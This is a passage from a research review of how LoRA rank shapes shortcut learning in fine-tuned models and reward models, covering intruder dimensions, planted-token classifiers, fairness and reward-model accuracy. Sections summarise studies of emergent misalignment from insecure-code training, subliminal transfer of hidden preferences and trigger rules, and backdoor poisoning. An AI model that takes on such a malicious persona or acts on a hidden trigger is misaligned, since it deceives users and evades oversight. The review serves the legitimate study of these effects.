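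2. Take the ten strongest output directions of W′.
3. Measure the cosine similarity of each one with every output direction of W (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).
4. If the highest similarity is below a chosen threshold, count the direction as an intruder dimension.

An intruder dimension is a strong direction in the new matrix that resembles no single direction in the old one, though it may still be a mixture of many old directions. For example, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the old directions would have a similarity of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

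Low rank encourages intruders by concentrating an update in a few directions. Suppose the tenth-strongest direction of W has a singular value of 5, and training makes a change whose squared strengths add up to 64. A rank-1 adapter must put the whole change into one direction, whose strength of 8 is enough to enter the top ten. If full fine-tuning spreads the same total evenly over 1,024 directions, each has a strength of only 0.25. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) developed a theory of how strong an update must be to create an intruder in a given layer. Its predictions were within a factor of two on 82% of the layers they examined, and full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in every layer.

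Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in Llama-2-7B models with adapters of rank up to 256, but not in one trained on mathematics with a rank-2048 adapter. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among their ten strongest directions.

The scale α matters as well as the rank. With α = 2r, the factor α/r that multiplies BA is always 2. With α fixed at 8, the factor falls to 1/32 at rank 256. Both settings gave the same accuracy on the training task, but with α = 8 intruders appeared at every rank, the updates were concentrated in fewer directions, and the models forgot more. An adapter with a high nominal rank can therefore make a nearly low-rank change. An experiment on reward models that raised r and left α fixed would change both the rank and the scaling factor.

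Intruders seem to cause forgetting. In one set of runs with RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text and no significant correlation with test accuracy. At high learning rates, which produced many intruders, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength, without further training, undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength instead made forgetting worse.

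*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* also reports an experiment in which RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row, with each LoRA adapter merged into the weights before the next task. Intruder dimensions, which are singular vectors with large singular values that are unlike any in the pretrained weights, accumulated over the sequence. The LoRA models got worse at earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did, and those with the lowest ranks lost the most. The same could happen to a reward model if developers update it with a new adapter each time they collect preferences. If the backbone gradually loses the knowledge it needs to recognise a correct answer, the reward model could come to rely more on length and formatting, which would still be easy to detect.

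There is less reason to worry about a reward model trained only once, since LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning in that case. There is also no evidence that intruder dimensions themselves encode shallow features. One could test this by shrinking the intruder dimensions in a LoRA reward model and scoring counterfactual pairs again.

### Amplifying what the model already has

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, offers a different hypothesis, that the constraint LoRA puts on training is responsible. On this account, a small adapter can't easily build new features specific to writing insecure code, but it can amplify a malicious persona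 that the model already has and that would write such code.

If that is right, misalignment should be highest at intermediate ranks, because a very small adapter would learn almost nothing and a very large one could learn to write insecure code without changing the model's personality. To test this, Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. Loss on new insecure code fell steadily as rank rose, but average misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50.

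Cundy acknowledges that the result is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about making a quick buck and one about the model's wish. Some misalignment also remained at the highest ranks. The decline there may be partly due to the scoring, because models that had learned the task better answered in code more often, and the judge tended to rate code as incoherent and so not count it. Cundy also had to compress the weights to four bits above rank 192 to save memory, and could not run full fine-tuning because it needed too much memory.

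In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the same kind of insecure code, once with a rank-32 adapter and once in full, for the same number of steps. The model trained with the adapter gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned model did so 0.3% of the time. Their explanation is similar to Cundy's, that the persona is a shortcut for lowering the loss and a model with enough capacity doesn't need it. However, the two runs also used different learning rates, 10⁻⁵ for the adapter and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning.

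Full fine-tuning gave no such protection when the training data were openly harmful. After the fully fine-tuned model was trained on bad medical advice, about 19% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. So extra capacity seems to help only when the model can fit the data by learning something narrower.

For reward models, the hypothesis predicts that a low-rank adapter will rely on whichever high-level features of the backbone correlate with the chosen answers. Length and polish are obvious candidates, but so is correctness if the backbone already represents it. The risk of relying on shallow features would be greatest where the backbone represents whether an answer looks thorough but not whether it is right, as might happen in a specialist field. Full fine-tuning could in principle build the missing feature if the preference data contained enough examples.

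### Preferences hidden in number sequences

Subliminal learning provides stronger evidence that rank affects what a model picks up. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers, then train another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it may start naming the cat as its favourite animal.

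Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank of the student's adapter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number sequences per dataset and asked the student about animals in 50 ways, 100 times each. The effect followed an inverted U, peaking at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles and owls. For wolves, the share of answers naming the animal changed with rank as follows (the untrained model's share was 8.9%):

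| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming a wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

Full fine-tuning had no effect. The results also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before each conversation. The wolf results come from students trained and tested with Qwen's default prompt. When the test used an empty prompt instead, the share at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. When both stages used a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the peak moved to rank 8 and reached 97.9%. The best rank in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to the best rank in another.

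*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the inverted U. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, but smaller adapters need larger learning rates when α = r, as in these experiments. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 examples from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student answered "cat" 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

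The method favours strong preferences because the learning rate was chosen to produce the strongest preference among student models that still wrote coherently. A developer would more likely choose the rate with the lowest loss on new data. When the rate was chosen that way, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but it was low at every rank for owls and dogs.

More data removed most of the difference. With 500,000 different sequences, students at every tested rank acquired the preference strongly, as did fully fine-tuned students. Repeating a small dataset was much less effective. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, high-rank students still showed a weaker preference than after two passes over 25,800. So subliminal learning does not require LoRA, but LoRA can make it happen with far less data.

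Penalising the size of the adapter's weights also has this effect. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences never named the cat. When a penalty on the squared size of the adapter's weights was added, the student named the cat 78% of the time, and almost all of the weight change lay along one or two directions per matrix. Feng and colleagues conclude that restricting an update favours simple solutions, and that a love of cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of number sequences.

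A simple change to the weights need not be a shallow one, so this doesn't necessarily show that low rank makes models shallow. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to count letters in a text, and the students trained only on its answers to ordinary instructions. Students trained at ranks 1 to 128 picked up the skill about equally well, and fully fine-tuned students gained about half as much. A hidden rule to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name transferred best at ranks 3 to 8. Low rank seems to favour whatever the model can learn through a few directions, which can include a useful skill.

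### The same effect with preference pairs

One of Feng and colleagues' experiments comes closer to reward modelling. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores each answer by multiplying a constant, β, by the change in the answer's log-probability since the start of training, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these scores. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

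The researchers took pairs from ordinary preference datasets, including 37,209 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They selected pairs for which adding the instruction "You really love owls" made a one-billion-weight model favour the chosen answer more. Then they trained a copy of the model on these pairs without the instruction and counted how many of its short stories contained owls. Wherever the preference for owls transferred, it transferred more strongly with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning. Among the adapters, rank mattered less than it did with number sequences, and on some datasets it made little difference.

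Accuracy did not reliably show how strongly the model had learned the hidden preference. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 improved the model's accuracy on new pairs and made owls more common in its stories. Raising β to 0.64 improved accuracy further but made owls less common. Two reward models with the same accuracy could likewise have learned an unwanted pattern to different degrees.

If this carries over, a low-rank reward model trained on a small dataset should learn faint patterns that run through many pairs, such as one annotator's taste in phrasing, more quickly than a fully fine-tuned one. This is less clear for length, because it is a strong signal in most preference data and full fine-tuning learns it easily too. A preference label also contains less detail to memorise than a list of numbers, which may make the gap between the methods smaller. With several hundred thousand varied pairs,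 the gap might close altogether.

### Shorter answers under rubric rewards

In the one experiment that measured length directly, LoRA resisted it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-weight language model, to answer medical questions. A judge, itself a language model, scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The researchers compared full fine-tuning with rank-32 adapters on all attention and MLP matrices, using three different reward signals. These are the scores on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which the untrained model scored 0.266:

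| Judge that supplied the reward | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, ignoring answers on which they disagreed strongly | 0.330 | 0.295 |

Better rewards helped only the fully fine-tuned models, but LoRA's answers were only a quarter to half as long as theirs. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, full fine-tuning increased the average answer length from 1,610 to 3,869 characters, and 43% of answers reached the 4,000-character limit. LoRA's answers averaged 1,629 characters, about the same as before training. The two models scored almost equally, so the extra length under full fine-tuning brought no measurable benefit.

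Liu, Harrington and colleagues suggest that the adapter's capacity limited its score. That seems unlikely, because the rewards contained little information relative to the adapter's size. Training used 6,400 answers, each with two ratings on a ten-point scale. Two such ratings contain less than seven bits, so the rewards contained fewer than 45,000 bits in total. A rank-32 adapter on this model has tens of millions of weights.

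Slow training is a likelier explanation. Both methods ran for 100 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, although adapters usually need a higher rate, and the reward rose more slowly in the LoRA run. Answers first became slightly shorter in all the runs, then grew steadily in most of the fully fine-tuned ones. The LoRA model may have been at an earlier stage of the same pattern. Full fine-tuning could also avoid long answers when length was explicitly penalised, scoring 0.314 with an average of 1,815 characters.

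The chat model in this experiment learned to write what a judge rewards, whereas a reward model has to learn to judge. If the adapter merely learned more slowly, a LoRA reward model stopped equally early would probably rely less on length than a fully fine-tuned one, but it would also predict preferences less accurately. Training it for longer, or at a higher learning rate, could remove both differences.

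## What happens when the rank is varied on data with a known shortcut?

If low rank itself makes models shallow, a model trained on data with a planted shortcut should rely on the shortcut more at rank 1 than at rank 64. Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) tested this on text classifiers in *LoRA Users Beware*. A higher rank usually increased the measured reliance on a faint shortcut and usually reduced it for a conspicuous one.

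### Planting dates in film reviews

The researchers added dates, country names or HTML tags to some of the texts in only one class of each dataset, such as positive film reviews. A date such as 2014-09-25 therefore predicted a positive label perfectly, though it had nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. The dates varied from text to text, so a model had to learn to respond to dates in general.

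The four datasets were IMDB (film reviews, two classes), a collection of financial sentences (three classes), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions with five options) and Bias in Bios (biographies labelled with one of 28 occupations). The models ranged from a Snowflake text encoder with 22 million weights to Llama-3-8B, and the adapters had ranks of 1, 16, 32 and 64. Sekhsaria and colleagues varied the share of texts they altered in the chosen class from 0% to 100%, adding to each altered text either a single token or enough tokens to equal 5% or 10% of its length. The results below come from runs in which they altered half of the class.

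They then tested each model on a clean test set and on a copy with tokens added in the same way as in training. Their measure, which they call "accuracy degradation", is the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) on the altered copy minus that on the clean set. Despite the name, a positive value means that the model did better when the tokens were present.

These are the gaps, in percentage points, for the larger Snowflake model (335 million weights) on IMDB:

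| Tokens added to each altered review | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country names, 10% of length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of length | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Dates, 10% of length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

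With one country name or tag, the gap grew with rank. The smallest Snowflake model showed the same trend with a single token. With a single date, however, the gap shrank slightly as rank rose. Moving the date to the beginning of the review or to a random position made little difference. With many tokens, the gap fell as rank rose, mostly between ranks 1 and 16.

### Exceptions and the fully fine-tuned baseline

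Sekhsaria and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning, but only on IMDB and only for five of the six models in their main comparison. The LoRA columns here are for tokens equal to 10% of the text:

| Model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, 22 million weights | 20.14 | 8.26 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| Snowflake, 335 million | 11.61 | 4.59 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
| OpenELM, 270 million | 18.51 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
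| OpenELM, 3 billion | 8.64 | 2.03 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 6.23 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Not reported |

For the three smallest models, full fine-tuning gave a gap about the same as or smaller than the gap at rank 64. For the two models with three billion weights, it gave a larger gap than any adapter. The description of the full fine-tuning runs doesn't give their learning rate or the number of planted tokens, so the last column may not be strictly comparable. Still, these runs show that models can learn this shortcut without any restriction on rank.

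The pattern is less consistent on the other datasets. In 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset with many tokens, the gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1. In the other seven it was larger, and three of those are on Bias in Bios, where only four models were tested. Between ranks 16 and 64, no gap changed by more than 1.7 points. This agrees with Sun and Troitskii's result on CivilComments, where ranks from 16 to 256 made little difference at matched accuracy.

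Many of these differences could be noise. The error bars in the paper's charts combine several random seeds with different token positions, but Sekhsaria and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used, and their tables have no error estimates.

### A small gap can hide strong reliance

In the altered test set, each token appears only in texts of the class it predicts. The gap therefore measures how many mistakes the token corrects, so a model that makes few mistakes without the token can't have a large gap.

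On IMDB, the date token appears in half of the reviews of one class, or a quarter of all reviews, so the gap can't exceed 25 points. Suppose two models label every review with a date as positive. Without the dates, the first correctly labels 20% of the positive reviews and the second 84%. Adding the dates raises their accuracy on the altered reviews by 80 and 16 points, which gives gaps of 20 and 4 points across all reviews. The gaps differ even though both models would label a scathing review positive if it contained a date.

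A rank-64 model in the same paper behaved similarly. Every review of one class in its training data contained a single date. When Sekhsaria and colleagues added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, the model assigned 24,686 of them to that class. They didn't report this test for other ranks or for models trained with half of the class altered. So a smaller gap at higher rank may mean only that the model classifies clean reviews better, and it may still rely on the date whenever a review contains one.

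The limit also explains the results on CommonSenseQA, where the gap can't exceed about 10 points because there are five classes. Both Snowflake models and the smaller OpenELM model had gaps between 9.0 and 10.0 points at every rank, so they must have chosen the marked option almost always when the token was present and almost never when it was absent. These small models probably couldn't answer the questions, which left the token as the only useful cue.

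### Why the effect of rank reverses

In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, an honours thesis at Brown University, Mateos Salles (2026) proposes an explanation for the reversal. The planted token shifts the hidden state in nearly the same direction in every text, so the adapter needs only one direction to learn it but many to understand the text. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make a similar assumption about shortcuts in their theorem. Mateos Salles argues that with a single token, the model can reach a low loss by following the token, and extra rank only helps it do so more cleanly. With many tokens, the model learns the shortcut quickly and the gradient from the shortcut fades. The model then learns about the text from the remaining gradient, and a higher-rank adapter can use more of that gradient.

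Mateos Salles does not present this as a formal proof, and the first half of the argument has a problem. Half of the positive reviews have no date in either condition. On IMDB's 25,000 training reviews, the rule "positive if there is a date, otherwise negative" gets 18,750 right, or 75%, regardless of how many dates each altered review contains, so one date is no more sufficient than twenty. The thesis also derives a ratio between the gradient from the text's content and the gradient from the token, but it grows with rank for both faint and conspicuous shortcuts, so the formula alone doesn't predict a reversal.

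A simpler explanation, which neither work tests directly, is that higher-rank adapters learned more in the same number of steps. A model first learns to detect the token, which widens the gap, and then learns to evaluate the review, which narrows it. A single country name is hard to detect among hundreds of words, so after a short run a rank-64 model has learned to detect it but a rank-1 model barely has. When tokens make up 10% of the text, even the rank-1 model detects them, but only the higher-rank models have also learned to evaluate the review.

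Longer training removed most of the apparent harm from low rank, which supports this account. Sekhsaria and colleagues state that they trained every model to convergence, but their main IMDB figures for the smallest Snowflake model come from runs of only 500 steps. At that point, the model's gap was 13.2 points larger at rank 1 than at rank 64. The difference fell to 2.7 points after 5,000 steps and to 0.9 after 30,000.

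Two other results are consistent with this. With one token per review, the smallest Snowflake model trained with the LoRA variant DoRA had gaps of 2.23, 6.50, 6.26 and 5.74 points at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64. The gap therefore rose and then fell within a single set of runs. A date also stands out more in a film review than a country's name does, which could explain why the larger Snowflake model was already past the peak at rank 1 when the token was a date.

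*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how much accuracy can vary with rank when models must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa's accuracy was 44.6% at rank 1, 60.7% at rank 16 and 66.7% with full fine-tuning, all with one random seed. BERT scored 33.3% at rank 1, no better than guessing among three classes. At a very low rank, a model can fail to learn either the task or the shortcut. This may be why the smallest Snowflake model had a gap of exactly zero at rank 1 on both the financial sentences and the biographies.

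### What the abstracts emphasise

The 2025 abstract of *LoRA Users Beware* reports that raising the rank can increase or decrease reliance on a shortcut, but it overstates the increase by calling reliance on a faint shortcut "proportional to the LoRA rank". In the larger Snowflake model, raising the rank from 1 to 64 multiplied the gap for a country name by about 4.5, not 64, and reduced the gap for a date. The abstract also attributes shortcut learning to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, although the fully fine-tuned models learned the same shortcut.

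A later abstract for *LoRA Users Beware*, listed by the machine learning conference ICLR, gives only the second direction: LoRA setups that use fewer resources are more vulnerable to "aggressive attacks", meaning the conspicuous shortcuts. Someone who read only this version could easily conclude that a lower rank always makes a model shallower. The abstract of Mateos Salles's thesis again gives both directions.

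### A shortcut without exceptions

Mateos Salles also ran the experiment on images, with a different result. The model was the image encoder of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and the task was to recognise ten kinds of object. Each class had its own patch, added to a given share of its images. The last column is for training only a new final layer on top of the frozen encoder:

| Share of images with a patch | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Final layer only |
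|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 77.2 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 16.7 |

When every training image had a patch, the gap reached 89.4 points at rank 16, so accuracy on clean images was at most 10.6%, which is close to guessing. The patches predicted every label, so the model could fit the training data without recognising the objects, and extra rank didn't help. When a quarter of the images had no patch, the gap was at most 4.4 points under every method. The share of images without the shortcut mattered far more than the rank.

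The last column suggests that tighter restrictions don't always make a model shallower. Training only the final layer is more restrictive than a rank-1 adapter, yet it led to much less reliance on a perfect shortcut. As in Trivedi and colleagues' experiment with photographs and digits, the frozen encoder already represented the objects well, and training couldn't change it to favour the patches.

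### Hidden triggers

Backdoor attacks poison the training data with a trigger that works much like the planted dates. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, found that LoRA resists such triggers better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which corrupts the training data to make the model worse in general.

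Their theory concerns an idealised, infinitely wide network in which the two methods differ in only one layer. Early LoRA training is limited to the few directions in A, so an adapter can miss part of the trigger's signal. It can also miss useful detail, which would explain why it is less robust to generally corrupted data. The two methods become equivalent as the rank approaches the full width of the layer, provided A starts with suitably scaled random numbers.

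The theory therefore predicts that low rank reduces reliance on a faint trigger, as it did when the trigger was a single country name or HTML tag. But the theory equates robustness with lower sensitivity to the training data, and a less sensitive adapter may also learn the task more slowly.

### Unequal accuracy between groups

Fairness studies are relevant because a shortcut that works for most examples can fail for a minority group. Researchers can look for such failures by comparing accuracy across groups, without planting a token. But unequal accuracy can have other causes, such as too few examples of a group.

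In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on hate speech detection, face classification, translation and language modelling. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in overall performance on every task, though some tasks needed a higher rank, so the two methods were much closer in accuracy than in the planted-token experiments. They found no consistent pattern of LoRA treating groups less equally. In one of the exceptions, a LoRA-tuned image model was worse at judging the ages of Black people than the fully fine-tuned one, but the difference disappeared when they switched to a stronger backbone.

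Ding and colleagues found that ranks up to 768 made no difference to accuracy or fairness on face classification. Their translation test is more relevant here because one version of its training data contained a known bias. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a model translating into English must choose a gender, and in this version the correct translation always followed the stereotype for the occupation. Models trained on this data learned the stereotype with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, though Llama-2-7B learned it less with LoRA. They also trained Mistral-7B at ranks from 1 to 4,096 and found that once the rank was high enough for good translations, raising it further hardly changed the bias.

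Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on inoffensive completions of prompts about gender and sexuality. At low ranks, the models kept most of their toxic behaviour, while full fine-tuning removed most of it. The low-rank models' next-word probabilities also stayed closer to those of the original models.

In a second experiment, Das and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews and other short texts, with one group of examples scarcer than the other. For GPT-2 on film reviews, in one of the two settings they tabulate, the difference in accuracy between the groups was 7.8 points at rank 2, 3.4 at rank 64 and 2.0 with full fine-tuning. For the larger OPT-1.3B, rank had little effect. On the short texts, its difference was 3.8 points at rank 2 and 3.4 with full fine-tuning. (Its film review results are identical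 in both settings, which looks like a copying error.)

The two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Das and colleagues generally trained each model once, for a single pass through the data, and did not compare models at equal accuracy. Their low-rank models may simply have learned less. In both studies, LoRA's disadvantage shrank or disappeared with a stronger backbone. The toxicity result concerns behaviour the model had before fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence that a low-rank reward model would learn new shortcuts more readily.

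### From planted tokens to preference pairs

A planted date is a more reliable cue than length. Every training text with a date belonged to the same class, so the date never predicted the wrong label, whereas favoring the longer answer is wrong whenever the shorter one is preferred. But only half the texts in one class had dates, while almost every preference pair has a longer answer, so length can lower the loss on more of the data.

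A classifier learns from single texts and their classes, while a reward model learns only from the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A date in the prompt that raised both scores equally therefore wouldn't affect the loss. Only a feature that differs between the two answers can become a shortcut on its own.

The form of training can matter a lot. When Mateos Salles trained all of CLIP to match images with captions, the gap was usually below a tenth of a point, even with a patch in every image of the chosen class. He attributes this to the captions, which didn't mention the patch and so gave the model a fixed target unrelated to it. Preference pairs don't provide such a target. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) plants shortcuts in preference training, but compares training methods instead of ranks.

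These experiments give little reason to expect rank to matter much for reward models with adapters of rank 16 or more. The risk is greater at rank 1, especially if training is short and the task is hard for the backbone. On CommonSenseQA, Llama-3.2-3B had a gap of 9.88 points at rank 1, close to the maximum, but only 3.45 at rank 16. On the easier film reviews, its gap was small at both ranks. Reward models are often trained for a single pass, so training might well end while a rank-1 adapter still relies mainly on length. A longer run or a higher learning rate could correct this.

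## Do low-rank reward models differ from fully fine-tuned ones?

Low-rank and fully fine-tuned reward models usually differ in accuracy by less than three percentage points. It is unknown whether they differ in how much they rely on shallow features. No study appears to have compared reliance on length, style or agreement with the user across ranks, or between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Existing comparisons mostly measure accuracy on held-out pairs.

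The question still matters in practice because developers continue to train reward models with LoRA. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), for example, describes reward models made by training adapters for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 95,017 preference pairs.

### Accuracy at ranks 1 to 16

In the main comparison, from 2024, Sidahmed and colleagues trained reward models on three sizes of PaLM 2 (XXS, XS and S, the largest), a Google language model from 2023. They fully fine-tuned each size in some runs and trained attention-only adapters in others.

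Three of the four datasets contain preference pairs. In the first, people picked the less harmful of two replies. The second compares Reddit comments by their votes, and the third has human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. In the fourth, the reward model judges whether a single action on a phone screen is correct. A dash means there is no result for that setting.

| Backbone | Training | Harmlessness | Reddit comments | Reddit summaries | Phone actions |
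|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Full | 76.6% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| S | LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 92.2% |
| S | LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 92.0% |
| S | LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| S | LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 77.2% | 90.8% |
| XS | Full | 77.0% | 82.0% | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| XS | LoRA, rank 8 | 76.8% | 82.6% | – | 89.2% |
| XS | LoRA, rank 4 | – | 81.8% | 76.8% | 89.7% |
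| XXS | Full | 73.4% | 80.2% | 75.4% | 84.4% |
| XXS | LoRA, rank 8 | 72.5% | 79.3% | – | 87.1% |
| XXS | LoRA, rank 4 | – | 77.8% | 73.2% | 85.8% |

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that rank has no significant effect on reward models and that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Their results mostly support this. With the largest backbone, rank 4 was more accurate than rank 16 on all three preference datasets. Even rank 1 came within 2.3 points of full fine-tuning in every comparison.

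The match is less exact than suggested by the paper's summary, though, which uses the rank-4 results for the preference datasets. On Reddit summaries, rank 4 was the only rank that beat full fine-tuning, and the other three were 1.4 to 1.7 points behind. On Reddit comments, full fine-tuning beat every adapter on the largest backbone by 1.0 to 2.3 points. If the researchers used all 18,409 comparisons in that dataset's test split, the sampling error of each accuracy is about 0.3 points. Differences between training runs could still explain the gap, and the table has no error estimates.

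Sidahmed and colleagues also report that adapters do slightly worse than full fine-tuning on the smallest backbone and catch up on the largest. On Reddit summaries, the rank 4 adapter was 2.2 points behind full fine-tuning with the XXS backbone, 1.3 behind with XS and 1.0 ahead with S. The trend was the same for harmlessness at rank 8 but reversed for phone actions, where the adapter was 2.7 points ahead on the smallest backbone and 1.1 behind on the largest. The preference results fit the idea that an adapter has less to change when the backbone is stronger.

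All of these test sets come from the same sources as the training data, and Sidahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the models' behaviour on other data needs more study. They also trained chat models, but used the same reward model for every chat model on a given dataset, so we can't tell from those results whether a chat model learns worse habits from a LoRA reward model than from a fully fine-tuned one.

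### When adapters alone fall short

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had less success with LoRA in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*. They wanted to average the scores of several reward models and, to save memory, gave each one its own adapter on a shared Llama backbone with seven billion weights. They found that training only the adapters did not work well, so they first fine-tuned the whole backbone on one preference dataset and then trained the adapters on another.

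Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to the backbone not having been trained to predict rewards. But Sidahmed and colleagues' frozen backbones hadn't been trained to do so either, and adapters worked there. An unsuitable learning rate could also explain the result. Sidahmed and colleagues found that the best learning rate for adapters was 20 times the best rate for full fine-tuning on harmlessness, and 10 times on Reddit summaries.

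Freezing the backbone and training only the head is an even tighter restriction, equivalent to an adapter of rank zero. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compares this with ordinary reward model training on Gemma-2B, using rank-32 adapters in the main experiments. One test set came from the same source as the training pairs. The other, HHH-Alignment, uses different prompts and answers and tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

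| Training pairs | Same source, frozen | Same source, tuned | HHH-Alignment, frozen | HHH-Alignment, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2% | 66.1% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 73.4% |

The frozen model learned almost nothing from 50 times as much data, even though its head was a small nonlinear network and the tuned model's head was linear. Good reward models on this backbone apparently need features that its final hidden state does not provide, and adapters can supply at least some of them.

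With only 8,000 pairs, however, tuning the backbone improved results on familiar data but worsened them on unfamiliar data. The paper attributes this to distortion of useful features from pretraining. Trivedi and colleagues saw a similar effect on images when they compared training only the final layer with full fine-tuning. If the effect also holds between low-rank and full fine-tuning, a low-rank reward model trained on little data might generalise better than a fully fine-tuned one. The reward-model paper can't settle this because its only fully fine-tuned reward model used a different backbone and dataset.

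The adapted models showed signs of shallowness. After training on 400,000 pairs, the Gemma reward model was right on 95.5% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs but only 38.0% of its harder chat pairs, where many of the worse answers look attractive. Guessing would give 50%. A reward model built on the larger Mistral-7B, with the same rank and training data, scored 52.4% on the harder pairs. Low rank did not prevent this 14-point improvement, but we don't know how either base model would have scored with full fine-tuning.

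### Rank sweeps on other preference models

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, varied the rank of a different kind of preference model. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and predicts that people will prefer statements whose embeddings are close to that of their own written opinion. Like a reward model, it is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, but its score is the similarity between two texts. The researchers tested it on 11 collections of opinions and votes, mostly from online political discussions.

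| Rank | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% | 67.1% | 63.8% |

The model scored 65.2% before any fine-tuning, so the rank-64 adapter made it worse. Blair and colleagues explain that 750 training examples and 46 steps were too few to determine so many weights, and that the extra capacity overwrote useful structure in the embeddings. Their explanation agrees with Arunan J's theory that extra rank adds noise when data are scarce.

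The learning rate could also be responsible. The researchers chose it together with rank 16 and kept it for every other rank in the sweep. They ran the sweep with a single random seed. In another experiment, a rank-64 adapter with a tenth of that learning rate reached 67.0%, although it also had more training examples of a different kind.

Other evidence from preference training is more limited. *LoRTA* (2024), which introduces an even smaller adapter, reports that higher ranks did not improve a Llama-2-7B chat model trained with DPO. Again, comparing accuracy or loss across ranks does not show which features the model used.

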